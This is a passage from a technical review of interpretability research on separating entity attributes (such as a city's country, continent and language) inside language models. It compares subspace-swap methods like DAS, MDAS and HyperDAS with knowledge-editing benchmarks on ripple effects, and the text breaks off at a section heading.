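Two later studies tested new methods on the same task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition based on MIB. One team entered two variants of DAS for Llama-3.1. The simpler one passes the rotated features through tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. The other adds a small neural network that can mix the features before tanh is applied.

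| Llama-3.1, best layer | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with tanh | 89 | 79 | 79 |
| DAS with a small network and tanh | 89 | 78 | 79 |

The largest gain was 15 points, for the country, which had been the hardest of the three attributes. With the random subspace as the baseline, the simpler variant closes 71% of the gap for the continent, 57% for the country and 51% for the language.

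Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible featurizer may learn the attribute itself instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) supports this worry with results from a logic task, where flexible non-linear maps often scored above 0.8 even on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. The worry is less pressing for the competition results because the variant without the extra network did just as well, and Arad and colleagues describe the extra network as active only during training. A test on a randomly initialised Llama would show how much of the gain depends on the model's own knowledge of cities.

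The second study, by Muratore and Mathis, changes the training labels so that no correct answers are needed. The researcher lists the possible answers, and training moves the edited model's probabilities for them towards the unedited model's. The unedited model's probabilities come from the source prompt if the question is about the target, and from the base prompt otherwise. This did about as well as DAS on the multiple-choice tasks in MIB. On the city task, it scored 80, 60 and 64 in Gemma-2 and 77, 63 and 67 in Llama-3.1, each one to seven points below DAS.

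Poor labels are probably the problem. For the city task, the list contained the values of all three attributes, and the model often spread its probability widely over them. On prompts about the continent, the highest-ranked answer on the list was correct only 43.8% of the time. Such targets provide less information for training an edit, so the edit's lower scores are weak evidence about whether the attributes can be separated.

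## Which attributes come apart, and should they?

An Iso score averages over all the off-target attributes, so it doesn't show which of them an edit disturbed. For cities, Huang and colleagues took the edits that DAS and MDAS had learned for each of the six attributes and measured how often each edit produced the source city's value for that attribute and for the other five. This gives a six-by-six grid for each method. The diagonal holds the ordinary Cause scores, and the other cells show side effects, which a well-isolated edit would keep near zero.

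### Pairs of city attributes in Llama2-7B

In the DAS grid, editing any city attribute also tended to change the continent and the time zone. Editing the continent, for example, changed the time zone 62% of the time. MDAS removed much of this effect, so attributes that weren't edited changed at only low rates. It separated language from continent, but country and language remained hard to separate, as did latitude and longitude.

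The time zone result depends partly on wording. Many of RAVEL's time zones are labels such as "Asia/Shanghai", which begin with the continent's name, and the score depends on the token that the model predicts. A model that now places Paris in Asia may therefore also start its time zone with "Asia". Other prompts ask for an offset such as UTC+5:30, which avoids this problem. Some of the 62% probably comes from the continent's name in the label, which makes it more surprising that MDAS could mostly separate the two attributes.

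The scores for each target put an upper limit on how entangled any pair of attributes can be. The table gives the results for new cities, with the last column calculated from the Iso scores. A city has five off-target attributes, so an Iso score of 93.1 means that their failure rates add up to 5 × 6.9 = 34.5 points, and no single attribute can have failed more than 34.5% of the time.

| Target | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | MDAS: Cause | MDAS: Iso | Highest possible failure rate for one other attribute under MDAS |
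|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 | 39.5 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 | 86.5 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 | 43.0 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 | 34.5 |
| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 | 35.5 |

So when MDAS edited the longitude, the latitude stayed the same in at least 65% of tests. But the edit worked only 46% of the time, so it could still have disturbed the latitude three quarters as often as it changed the longitude. For the country, the limit is too loose to be useful, because MDAS could have changed the language every time it changed the country and still scored 82.7.

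Without the isolation loss, country edits disturbed the other attributes most, and continent and time zone edits disturbed them least. This fits how the attributes depend on each other, because changing the country can easily change the continent, language and time zone too, while changing the continent doesn't require a particular country. There are also only six continent values to transfer, which may be enough to explain the difference.

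Latitude and longitude are only weakly related, so dependence can't explain why editing one also changes the other. One possible reason is that both answers are numbers. Another is that neither coordinate has a direction that works for cities in general, since the linear classifiers described earlier could rarely predict either one for a new city. Without such a direction, an edit to one coordinate may change whatever identifies the city, and so change the other coordinate too.

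The same pairs were hard to separate for all five supervised methods: the adversarial probe, DBM, MDBM, DAS and MDAS. These methods train on different objectives, and two of them can only select whole neurons, so the pattern is not due to one loss function. It could still depend on the model, the prompts or the place edited, which were the same for all five. In the two newer models that Mueller and colleagues tested, the continent was again much easier than the country or the language to edit without changing other attributes.

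### The layer at which a country can be edited alone

How well an attribute separates from the others also depends on the layer. In Llama2-7B, MDAS edits to the country changed the answer fairly often from layer 8 onwards, but Iso did not rise from 0.5 to 0.8 until layer 16. Before layer 8, Cause was low because the subspaces that MDAS found did not work for cities outside the training set.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the model gradually disentangles the attributes. One would expect this if the model computes several attributes from a shared stored variable, because an edit can separate the attributes only after the model has computed each one.

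An edit can also be made at too late a layer. In GPT-2 small, a much smaller model with 12 layers, Chaudhary and Geiger found that DAS scored about 95 in the first seven layers and then declined. They attribute the decline to the model moving its knowledge about the city away from the city's token, after which an edit at that token changes a copy the model no longer uses.

In GPT-2 small, country and continent were separable almost from the start, without the slow improvement seen in Llama2-7B. This may be because Chaudhary and Geiger tested on cities that also appeared in training, whereas the Llama2-7B curve is for cities that did not.

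### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

Country and continent are the most interesting pair to separate, because a city's country determines its continent. Chaudhary and Geiger limited their study to this pair. GPT-2 small does poorly on geography questions, so they put five solved examples before each question and kept only cities for which the model gave the correct country and continent. They also required each city's name to be a single token, which left 40 cities.

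The table gives their results at layer 1. The masks select which neurons or autoencoder features to swap. The autoencoder is OpenAI's, the best of the four they tested.

| Method | Country edit: country changed | Country edit: continent kept | Average | Continent edit: continent changed | Continent edit: country kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask over neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 48 | 97 | 72 |
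| Mask over autoencoder features | 95 | 51 | 73 | 49 | 97 | 73 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 | 99 | 96 |

Only DAS achieved both goals. Both masks failed on the continent, and neither scored higher than the estimate of about 73 given earlier for an empty edit.

The test that gave DAS its high scores was easy because it used the same 40 cities as training. Training used 1,120 of the 1,600 pairs for each target and the test used 320, so each city was, on average, the base in 28 training pairs and the source in 28. GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 dimensions, so training could easily find directions that work only for these 40 cities.

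This is poor evidence for a general "country" subspace, but it shows that the model doesn't always derive these cities' continent from a stored country. If it did, changing the country would have changed the continent too.

### Sorting cities by whether the swap works

An average can also hide differences between cities. Li and colleagues developed a way to find the inputs on which an edit works. They treat each prompt as a point and link two points if the swap gives the right answer in both directions. They then look for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. The search starts from each of the ten best-connected points in turn, adds points as long as the group meets that threshold, and keeps the largest group it finds. It then removes that group and repeats, up to a set number of groups. The remaining prompts form a final group on which the edit mostly fails.

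Li and colleagues trained a small network to compute "(p and q) or r" and found a direction that seemed to carry the final answer, with swaps that worked 78% of the time. In the largest group of inputs that this method produced, "p and q" was mostly false. The answer is r whenever "p and q" is false, which suggested that the direction carried r and not the full answer.

The same method, applied to the MDAS edit to a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, produced the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking groups described earlier. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the city. The edit failed for cities where people speak any other language. Swaps between English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities must mostly have failed too, or the search would have merged the two groups.

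Two further details fit the simpler explanation that the edit hardly ever changes the language. If it never did, the largest groups would be the most common languages. English and Spanish come first in Huang and colleagues' list of RAVEL's most frequent values for language, followed by Chinese, Russian and Portuguese. The share of linked pairs, about 10%, also fits. If a quarter of the cities were English-speaking and a fifth Spanish-speaking (invented shares), an edit with no effect would link 0.25² + 0.20², or about 10%, of pairs through those two languages alone.

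On this account, the cities that failed differ from the rest only in that too few others share their language. Li and colleagues found that with fewer groups, English split off first and Spanish second. If the edit does nothing, allowing more groups should split off the next most common language, and dropping all the same-language pairs should leave almost no links.

Li and colleagues also trained a classifier that predicted a city's group from sparse autoencoder features with 90% accuracy. This confirms that the model's activations contain information about language, but not that the swapped subspace does, because the classifier used the whole activation. The evidence from the logic puzzle was better because the main group could contain inputs with different answers, so a successful swap between them had to change something.

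### Should a Paris in Japan also be in Asia?

*SAEBench* describes the aim of an isolated edit as making the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. One could object that this aim is wrong, because Japan is in Asia. A model that places Paris in both Japan and Europe is inconsistent, so an edit that changed both the country and the continent would seem better.

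Researchers in *knowledge editing* take this view. They change a model's weights so that it permanently gives a new answer, for example after a country elects a new leader. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use the term *ripple effects* for the further changes that an edit implies. They argue that if an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, the model should also change its answers about the language spoken in Rome and the country where the Colosseum stands. RAVEL would count the change of language as an error.

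For an edit that gives Paris the country of Tokyo, the two standards compare as follows.

| Question about Paris | Correct answer in RAVEL | Correct answer if implications should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | Japan |
| Continent | Europe | Asia |
| Language | French | probably Japanese |
| Latitude | about 49 | depends on whether the city or the border moved |

Only the continent follows strictly from the country. The language is a reasonable guess, but people in a city that changed countries last year would still speak their old language. Whether the latitude should change depends on what the edit is supposed to mean. "Let the consequences follow" is therefore an incomplete instruction, because someone still has to decide which consequences count.

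Cohen and colleagues made these decisions by hand. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has several thousand edits and covers 54 relations, such as "mother" or "capital". For each relation, they listed the others that depend on it and wrote rules for working out the new values. Of their six tests, *logical generalization* checks that dependent facts change, and *relation specificity* checks that the entity's other facts stay the same. Relation specificity is close to Iso but leaves out the facts that ought to change.

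Scoring RAVEL this way would make some difference. Under the present rules, an edit that changed only the country and continent of every city would get 80 for Iso, because the continent is one of five off-target attributes and would always count as an error. If the continent were supposed to change, the edit would get 100. The MDAS edit to the country, which now scores 82.7 for Iso, could score anywhere from 63 to 97, depending on how many of its errors were about the continent. The new score would probably be nearer 63, because the side effects in the MDAS grid are small.

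### How well edited models handle consequences

Cohen and colleagues tested methods that change weights, including ROME, which rewrites part of one feed-forward block so that the model gives a new answer about a given subject. They counted only edits that had worked and only test questions the model could answer before the edit. They also tried leaving the weights alone and putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the two tests gave these results.

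| Edited entities | Method | Dependent facts changed correctly | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ROME | 54.3 | 38.9 |
| Random | New fact in the prompt | 71.1 | 69.6 |
| Popular | ROME | 22.0 | 20.6 |
| Popular | New fact in the prompt | 57.2 | 78.0 |

ROME did badly both at spreading the change to the fact's consequences and at leaving other facts alone, so overprotecting the other facts doesn't explain why the change failed to spread. Stating the fact in the prompt did better on both tests. When LLaMA reads a new fact as text, it can evidently work out many of the consequences and leave other facts alone, but rewriting the stored answer doesn't set off the same reasoning.

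The failures were also rarely repetitions of the old fact. In a sample of 200 questions that LLaMA got wrong after a ROME edit, it gave its original answer only 20.5% of the time. It declined to answer 45% of the time, with phrases such as "unknown", and otherwise said something wrong or irrelevant.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether editing a fact also changes the answers that depend on it. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Each question links two to four facts, and up to four of them may be edited. A question counts as correct if the model answers any one of three phrasings correctly. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the editing method MEMIT changed 96.2% of the individual facts, but the edited model answered only 7.0% of the chained questions correctly.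 Before editing, the model gave the original answers to 40.5% of them. With ROME, the edited model scored 7.4%, or 19.9% when the prompt encouraged it to reason step by step.

These chained questions are compatible with isolation. The currency of the country where Paris is located depends on the country by definition, so an edit that changed only the country should change the answer if the model looks up the country and then its currency. RAVEL has no questions of this kind, so an edit could in principle satisfy both benchmarks. The conflict is limited to direct facts about the same entity that follow from the edited fact, such as a city's continent when its country is edited.

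### What isolation is meant to measure

Huang and colleagues acknowledge the difference, writing that RippleEdits and MQuAKE deal with entailment between attributes, while RAVEL deals with disentanglement. They add that if two attributes can't be separated, this is itself a finding about how the model structures its knowledge. Chaudhary and Geiger draw the distinction by purpose, saying that model editing aims to control a model, whereas their experiments examine how a model builds and uses its own representations.

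The odd combination of Japan and Europe is useful for that purpose because no true sentence places a city in both. If the model can give both answers, they must depend on different parts of the activation. An edit that moved Paris to both Japan and Asia would make more sense, but we couldn't tell whether the model had derived the continent from the country or the edit had replaced both.

In these results, the attribute pairs with the strongest logical connection are not the hardest to separate, although they should be if models stored attributes according to their logical relations.

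| Pair | How they are related | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Country and continent | the country determines the continent | separate in GPT-2 small, on familiar cities |
| Continent and time zone | the time zone's label often includes the continent | mostly separate in Llama2-7B with MDAS |
| Language and continent | a language often suggests a continent | separate in Llama2-7B |
| Country and language | the country makes the language likely | entangled in Llama2-7B |
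| Latitude and longitude | only weakly related | entangled in Llama2-7B |

The first row comes from a different model and an easier test, so the comparison is rough, but it still counts against the simplest position on each side. Entanglement in the model doesn't show which attributes should change together, since an edit to the latitude should not change the longitude. A model can also store two facts separately even when one strictly implies the other. Anyone editing a model therefore can't rely on its internal structure to produce the right consequences, and will have to train for them or state the new fact in the prompt.

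### Side effects that follow the hierarchy

More recent work has looked at whether an edit aimed at one level of a hierarchy spreads to the levels above. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied chains such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia in four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They estimated a direction for each possible parent, such as "part of France". To move Paris to Germany, they changed its vector h in every layer to

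h + β‖h‖ (v_Germany − v_France)

where v is the direction for a country, ‖h‖ is the length of the vector, and β sets the strength of the edit. For locations, this made the new parent more probable than the old one in 55 to 65% of cases, depending on the model. That is a weaker result than making it the model's answer. Averaged over five kinds of hierarchy in Llama 3.1 8B, the new parent came first among all the options 31% of the time, up from 1% before the edit.

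The edits targeted only the direct parent, but they sometimes had consistent effects on the higher levels, changing an ancestor when the new parent implied a different one and preserving it otherwise. Success varied between models and kinds of hierarchy. This looks like the kind of consequence Cohen and colleagues want, and it arose without training for that purpose.

If editing the country also changes the continent, that doesn't show that the model reasons from one to the other. Sakata and colleagues compute the direction for France by averaging vectors for places in France, all of which are also in Europe. The direction may therefore include a component for Europe that these vectors share, in which case the edit changes the continent directly. The same ambiguity arises when DAS changes both attributes. The GPT-2 small result suggests that training for isolation can remove such a component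 where it exists.

Weight edits can also change associated facts, including ones that don't follow from the edit. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) compares edits to LLaMA-3 that make Galician the official language of the Soviet Union. After the ROME edit, the model also gave the capital as Santiago de Compostela, the capital of Galicia, and the continent as "Iberia". A method that edits individual neurons changed the language but kept Moscow and Europe. One example proves little about either method, but the error resembles the entanglement of country and language in Llama2-7B, since changing the language also changed other facts about the place.

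*Circuit-Diff* (2026) finds a similar association inside an edited model. After an edit changed an answer from Paris to Rome, the features that appeared at the subject's token included one that promotes the word "Italy", so the edit had also added the new city's country to the representation of the subject. This does not show whether the model would answer a question about the country correctly.

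### Can an edit spread to the right facts only?

If the same mechanism produces both wanted and unwanted side effects, getting the wanted ones may mean accepting the unwanted ones. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds for five editing methods on GPT-J, using the RippleEdits benchmark.

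| Method | Facts that should change and did | Facts that should stay but changed |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| MEMIT | 58.2 | 65.9 |
| PMET | 58.9 | 66.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| GLAME | 68.2 | 54.5 |
| Average | 62.5 | 64.7 |

On average, an edit was slightly more likely to disturb a fact that should stay the same than to update one that should change. AlphaEdit did both more often than ROME, as expected if the two effects were linked. But GLAME, which plans its edits using a graph of related facts, updated the most facts that should change and disturbed the fewest that should stay the same, so the link is not strict.

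The geometry resembles that of subspace swaps. A feed-forward block can act as a lookup table, in which an input vector called a key retrieves an output. Suppose an edit must add a vector r to the output for one key without changing another fact, whose key is at an angle t to the first. If both keys have length one, the simplest edit also adds r cos t to the other fact's output. Huang, Liu and colleagues prove, in effect, that an edit that leaves the other output exactly as it was must be at least 1/sin t times as strong as the simplest one. The same factor applies to non-orthogonal edits in the two-direction model. At 30 degrees, the weight change has to be twice as large.

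Their measurements partly agree with this. Facts that should have stayed the same changed more often the closer their keys were to the edited key. For facts that should have changed, moderate closeness helped, but very close keys could hurt when the new answers differed from each other. These are correlations across existing facts, not experiments that varied the distance. Huang, Liu and colleagues built a method on this analysis that plans the wanted changes together, limits those close to protected facts, and refuses an edit if it predicts failure. They report improvements of at least 7% on both kinds of test.

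Other methods focus on the wanted effects. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to find other facts to edit, and *PropMEND* (2025) trains a separate network to produce weight changes that spread to related questions. Both need a definition of which facts are related, as RippleEdits does.

An edit can also disturb facts that no such list would include. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) measures how much the representations of 11,427 facts from many fields overlap and uses this to predict which ones an edit will disturb. The rank correlation between its predictions and the actual effects was on average 62% higher than for an earlier measure based on gradients. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 0.2 to 0.32 or from 0.5 to 0.81. Measuring overlap in this way could help researchers choose the off-target attributes for a benchmark such as RAVEL, whose list for cities has only six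 facts, all chosen in advance by people.

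## Is the trade-off in the model or in the search?

MDAS could not separate a city's country from its language in Llama2-7B, or its latitude from its longitude. Huang and colleagues call the side effects within these pairs "seemingly unavoidable" and treat them as evidence about how the model organises its knowledge. But they observed only that training did not find a subspace that changes one attribute alone. If training can miss such a subspace, the model may still have one.

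A single edit that reliably changes the country without changing the language shows that the two can be separated, as long as the edit uses the model's own representation of the country. Very flexible methods may not do this. A failed search is less informative because it rules out only the kinds of edit it covered.

### What the original search left out

Huang and colleagues tried every layer of Llama2-7B, but each edit changed only the vector at the last token of the entity's name, at a single layer. For each attribute, they swapped one linear subspace, which was the same for every prompt. They acknowledge that a model may spread an attribute over several tokens or layers.

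Each of these restrictions could make separable attributes look entangled. If the name has several tokens, the edit leaves the earlier ones unchanged, and later layers can still read them. Editing only one layer causes a similar problem, because by layer 16 the tokens after "Paris" have already taken in information about Paris that the edit can't remove. A larger subspace might outweigh the remaining information, but it would also disturb the other attributes more. If two attributes have overlapping directions, an orthogonal swap can't fully change one without also changing the other. Even if a good subspace exists within these restrictions, gradient descent may not find it.

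### How HyperDAS searches

Sun and colleagues relaxed two of the restrictions, the fixed token and the fixed subspace, in Llama3-8B. Their method, HyperDAS, trains a second transformer, called a hypernetwork, to choose the details of each edit. For a country edit with the base prompt "Vienna is in" and the source prompt "I love Paris", it works as follows:

1. The hypernetwork receives a description of the target, "the country of a city". It combines this with Llama's activations on both prompts, from all layers, and produces a single vector.
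2. Using that vector, it scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, as well as the option of leaving each base token alone. Here it pairs "nna", the end of "Vienna", with "Paris".
3. It uses the same vector to adjust the subspace.
4. An ordinary subspace swap at the selected tokens follows, and Llama answers "France".

For step 3, the hypernetwork computes a vector v and applies a *Householder reflection*:

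H = I − 2vv′/(v′v), W = W₀H

All the attributes share W₀, a trained matrix with 128 orthonormal rows. Multiplying by H reflects each row across the plane perpendicular to v, so the rows stay orthonormal. For example, if v is (0, 1, −1), the row (0.6, 0.8, 0) becomes (0.6, 0, 0.8).

During training, an edit can blend several source tokens, because gradient descent can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice. During testing, each base token takes its new value from at most one source token. An extra loss prepares the hypernetwork for this by penalising it for using one source token in many places. For occupations, networks trained with no penalty, a moderate penalty or an excessive penalty all scored about 94 on Disentangle when they could blend tokens, but only the network trained with the moderate penalty still worked with one-to-one pairs.

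### Both scores rise for cities

The average Disentangle score rose from 76.0 for MDAS to 84.7 for HyperDAS. Each cell in the table below gives the Cause score, then the Iso score. The last two columns show variants that must choose positions by the same rule in both prompts.

| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS | Same rule for both prompts | Same rule, one network for all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
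| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 76.9 / 90.9 | 16.8 / 94.7 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 59.2 / 88.4 | 2.0 / 98.8 |
| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 47.1 / 89.1 | 6.1 / 97.3 |
| Physical object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 94.8 / 97.5 | 21.6 / 99.3 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 42.3 / 82.9 | 13.6 / 97.8 |
| Average Disentangle | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 | 54.8 |

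For cities, HyperDAS scored 15 points higher than MDAS on Cause and 16 points higher on Iso. If MDAS had already reached the limit of what the model allows, neither score could have risen without the other falling. HyperDAS removed about a third of MDAS's failures to change the target and nearly three quarters of its failures to preserve other attributes. If the new edits are genuine, at least that much of the trade-off for cities came from the search.

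Verbs improved even more, and together with cities they account for about four fifths of the gain in the average. The verb data cover only the past tense and the third-person singular, the two forms that MDAS could not separate in Llama2-7B. One possible explanation for that failure was that the model stores only the verb's identity. The high scores in Llama3-8B make this less likely, although the two models may differ.

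For the other three types, at most one of the two scores improved clearly. The results also provide little evidence about unfamiliar entities, because Sun and colleagues tested on new prompts but their training data included all 3,552 of RAVEL's cities.

HyperDAS takes about 2.4 times as much computation as MDAS for one training pass on the country attribute. It needs less memory to train all 23 attributes together, about 68 GB compared with 110 GB for MDAS. The extra computation may explain part of the improvement, but if so, the search still limited the earlier scores.

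HyperDAS changed more than one token in 53% of cases. This fits the idea that the last token of a name doesn't hold all the relevant information, though this percentage alone doesn't show how much the extra tokens helped.

### The same model under a worse search

Two simplified versions of HyperDAS, both tested on cities, help show where the gain comes from. In one, Sun and colleagues removed the attention layers that pass Llama's activations to the hypernetwork. The description alone then determines v, so each attribute has a fixed subspace, as in MDAS, but the method can still choose the tokens. This version scored 68.2 on Cause and 83.9 on Iso, both higher than MDAS. Choosing the tokens therefore seems to help even when the subspace doesn't vary from prompt to prompt.

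The other version replaces the hypernetwork with a table that stores one trained vector for each attribute. It scored 15.1 on Cause and 46.9 on Iso, an average of 31.0, well below the average of 50 for an edit that does nothing. In principle, the table could hold the same vectors that the first version computes from its descriptions, so a much better solution existed that training did not find. A researcher who had tried only this version might have concluded that the attributes of cities cannot be separated in Llama3-8B.

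### Reading and writing at the same place

If a model stores a city's country at a particular token, an edit should be able to read the country from that token in one prompt and write it to the corresponding token in another. HyperDAS can choose different positions for reading and writing, and with three-token city names it mostly did. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a symmetric variant, which can't treat the base and source prompts differently when it chooses positions.

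The symmetric variant's average is 76.9, hardly better than MDAS. Verbs account for 86% of the drop from 84.7, since their Cause score falls from 93.0 to 42.3. Cities keep their improvement, with Cause higher than before and Iso three points lower. The result for verbs therefore depends largely on reading and writing at different places, but the result for cities doesn't.

A single symmetric network for all five entity types did far worse and seldom changed the target. Llama3-8B can't be the limit, because separate symmetric networks found much better edits in it. Without the symmetry requirement, a single network for all types averaged 80.7. That network's Cause score for cities was only 58.8, three points above MDAS, so much of the improvement on cities depends on training a network for them alone.

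### A shortcut that needs no subspace

The hypernetwork could get a high Iso score by making no edit whenever the prompt was about an attribute other than the target. For example, if the target was the latitude and the base prompt was "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of", it could leave the model alone and the answer would still be "Austria".

Sun and colleagues' mask, which hides the question from the hypernetwork, blocks the shortcut if nothing before the entity's name reveals the question. But some of RAVEL's verb prompts begin with solved examples, such as "tell: tells; create: creates;", before the verb to be completed. The activation at that verb can already contain information about which form comes next. If the hypernetwork has access to this information, the shortcut is still available. Some city prompts also start with a solved example. Scoring only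 the prompts in which the name comes before any hint of the question would show how much this matters.

### Nearly identical subspaces

The reflection formula also limits how much the subspaces for different attributes can differ. A reflection leaves every direction in the shared subspace that is perpendicular to v unchanged, so it changes at most one of the 128 dimensions. The subspaces for any two attributes therefore share at least 126 dimensions. When a country edit and a latitude edit use the same tokens, they swap almost the same part of the activation.

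The remaining one or two directions, the choice of tokens, or changes in v from one prompt to the next must then separate the attributes. If changes in v account for most of the separation, HyperDAS has found good edits for individual prompts rather than one subspace that represents the country. But these changes seem to be only part of the explanation, because the version without access to Llama's activations used a fixed v for each attribute and still exceeded MDAS on both scores.

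Sun and colleagues compared the vectors v that the hypernetwork produced for different city attributes. All the vectors were similar, but those for the same attribute were closer together, which they suggest may explain how the method separates attributes. The vectors for latitude and longitude were highly similar, so the two attributes had almost the same subspace.

Latitude and longitude could still be entangled even though the average Iso score for cities is high. Six attributes form 30 combinations of a target and an off-target attribute. With an Iso score of 93.9 and equal weights, the failure rates of all 30 add up to 183 percentage points. Latitude and longitude could account for all of these points if editing either one disturbed the other about 92% of the time, though the real figure is probably lower.

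### Later methods

Arad and colleagues report a tanh variant of DAS that beat DAS on MIB, both at the best layer and on average across layers. The average country score in Llama-3.1 rose from 58 to 70. So DAS had not reached the limit there either, unless the new featurizer added information of its own. But MIB reports a single accuracy, so we can't tell whether both cause and isolation improved.

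*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that an attribute has the same directions everywhere in activation space. Its method, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), divides the space into regions, each with a centre and its own small set of directions. It learns these without labels. A trained mask then selects the centres and directions to use for each attribute.

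| Accuracy | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2, country | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2, language | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1, country | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1, language | 67.3 | 69.1 |

MFA matches DAS on the continent but not on the country or language. The scores come from different parts of the data, so gaps of a point or two mean little. When Shafran and colleagues restricted the mask to the centres in Gemma-2, the scores hardly changed (86 for the continent, 59 for the country and 64 for the language). The edit therefore works mainly by changing which region the activation is in, not by moving it along a direction within one region. The two methods are very different, yet both do poorly on country and language, which is some evidence that the difficulty lies in the model.

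Autoencoders leave more room for improvement. *AdaptiveK* (2025), a sparse autoencoder designed to adapt to the complexity of the text, scored about 0.6 on Cause and 0.65 on Iso. Its Cause score was roughly double that of other autoencoders with similar sparsity, and its Iso score was also higher, so the weaker autoencoders can't have reached the model's limit. But its combined score of about 0.63 is not far above the 0.5 of an edit that does nothing.

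The training data can also limit a search. Muratore and Mathis tested this on a different task, changing the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. They kept the model, layer, token and subspace size the same. Accuracy was 84.2% when the source prompts came only from the 108 base prompts, and rose to 90.8% when they were drawn from 383 prompts. A benchmark score from one fixed set of training pairs may therefore understate what a subspace at that layer and token can do.

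### Editing several layers at once

None of these methods edits several layers at once. Even HyperDAS, whose hypernetwork receives activations from all layers, edits only one. The closest test of multi-layer editing is in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026), which compares editing a small set of neurons in one layer with editing a set spread over many layers. Averaged over 12 tasks, spreading the edit improved accuracy substantially for the smallest sets, but with 64 or more neurons a single layer was enough.

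That experiment measured whether the model performed the intended task, not whether its other answers stayed the same. The same comparison is worth trying on RAVEL, because smaller edits spread over more layers might do less damage to other attributes. They might also do more, since each additional layer is another place where they can interfere. MDAS used subspaces of at least 32 directions, so the advantage for very small edits may not carry over.

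Searching many layers and tokens also takes a lot of computation, because DAS has to train a new subspace for each place. *PLOT* (2026) reduces the computation by first matching the effects of changing each variable with the effects of changing many candidate places, then looking for a more precise feature only at the best matches. This could make a wider search for separable attributes practical, but finding the right place doesn't by itself isolate the attribute.

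### What would point to the model

If the model itself entangles two attributes, widening the search should eventually stop helping. Methods with different assumptions should all struggle to separate those attributes, whichever tokens and layers they edit, while the same search separates other pairs of attributes. The edit should also fail on the pairs of cities it was trained on, even with a large subspace and long training. If it works on those pairs and fails only on new cities, the attributes can be separated for at least some cities, and the problem is generalisation.

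Failures that follow a clear rule are also more informative than scattered ones. Li and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2-2B-Instruct finds an answer by the position of the statement that contains it. Each prompt had ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. Swaps based on position worked mainly when the question was about one of the first three statements or the last, and mostly failed for those in the middle. The model probably relies on something other than position for the middle statements. A poorly trained subspace can't explain the failures, because the researchers swapped the whole vector and trained nothing.

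Country and language fit only part of this pattern. They have been hard to edit separately with many methods and in several models, but the gains from the tanh variant suggest that the search can still be improved. Latitude and longitude are a stronger candidate for entanglement in the model. Five methods separated them poorly in Llama2-7B, and HyperDAS, which chose its own tokens, still gave them almost the same subspace in Llama3-8B. But MIB includes neither attribute, so it provides no results for the newer methods on this pair.

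## Can a subspace pass both tests and still mislead?

Cause and Iso scores measure how an edited model answers. Researchers usually want to conclude that the unedited model uses the subspace to carry the attribute. High scores don't guarantee this, because a swap can produce the right answers through a mechanism that the unedited model never uses.

### A direction made of two ineffective parts

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how a linear subspace can pass both tests and still mislead. A swap along a direction can change an answer only if the base and source activations differ along it and later layers respond to it. A direction that really carries the attribute has both properties, but a direction can also get them by combining two unrelated parts. The *disconnected* part varies with the attribute but has no effect on later layers. The *dormant*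 part could change the answer but hardly varies across natural inputs.

Their example is a network that copies a number. It computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), from the input x. The output is 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second, plus the third, so the output equals x. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Swap | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
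| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row lies halfway between the first value, which is disconnected, and the second, which is dormant. The source exceeds the base by 0.71 × 4 = 2.83 along this direction, so the swap adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (2, 2, 0). The second value rises to 2, which adds 4 to the output and makes it correct, although the unedited network always carries x through the third value and never uses the second.

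### The same effect in GPT-2

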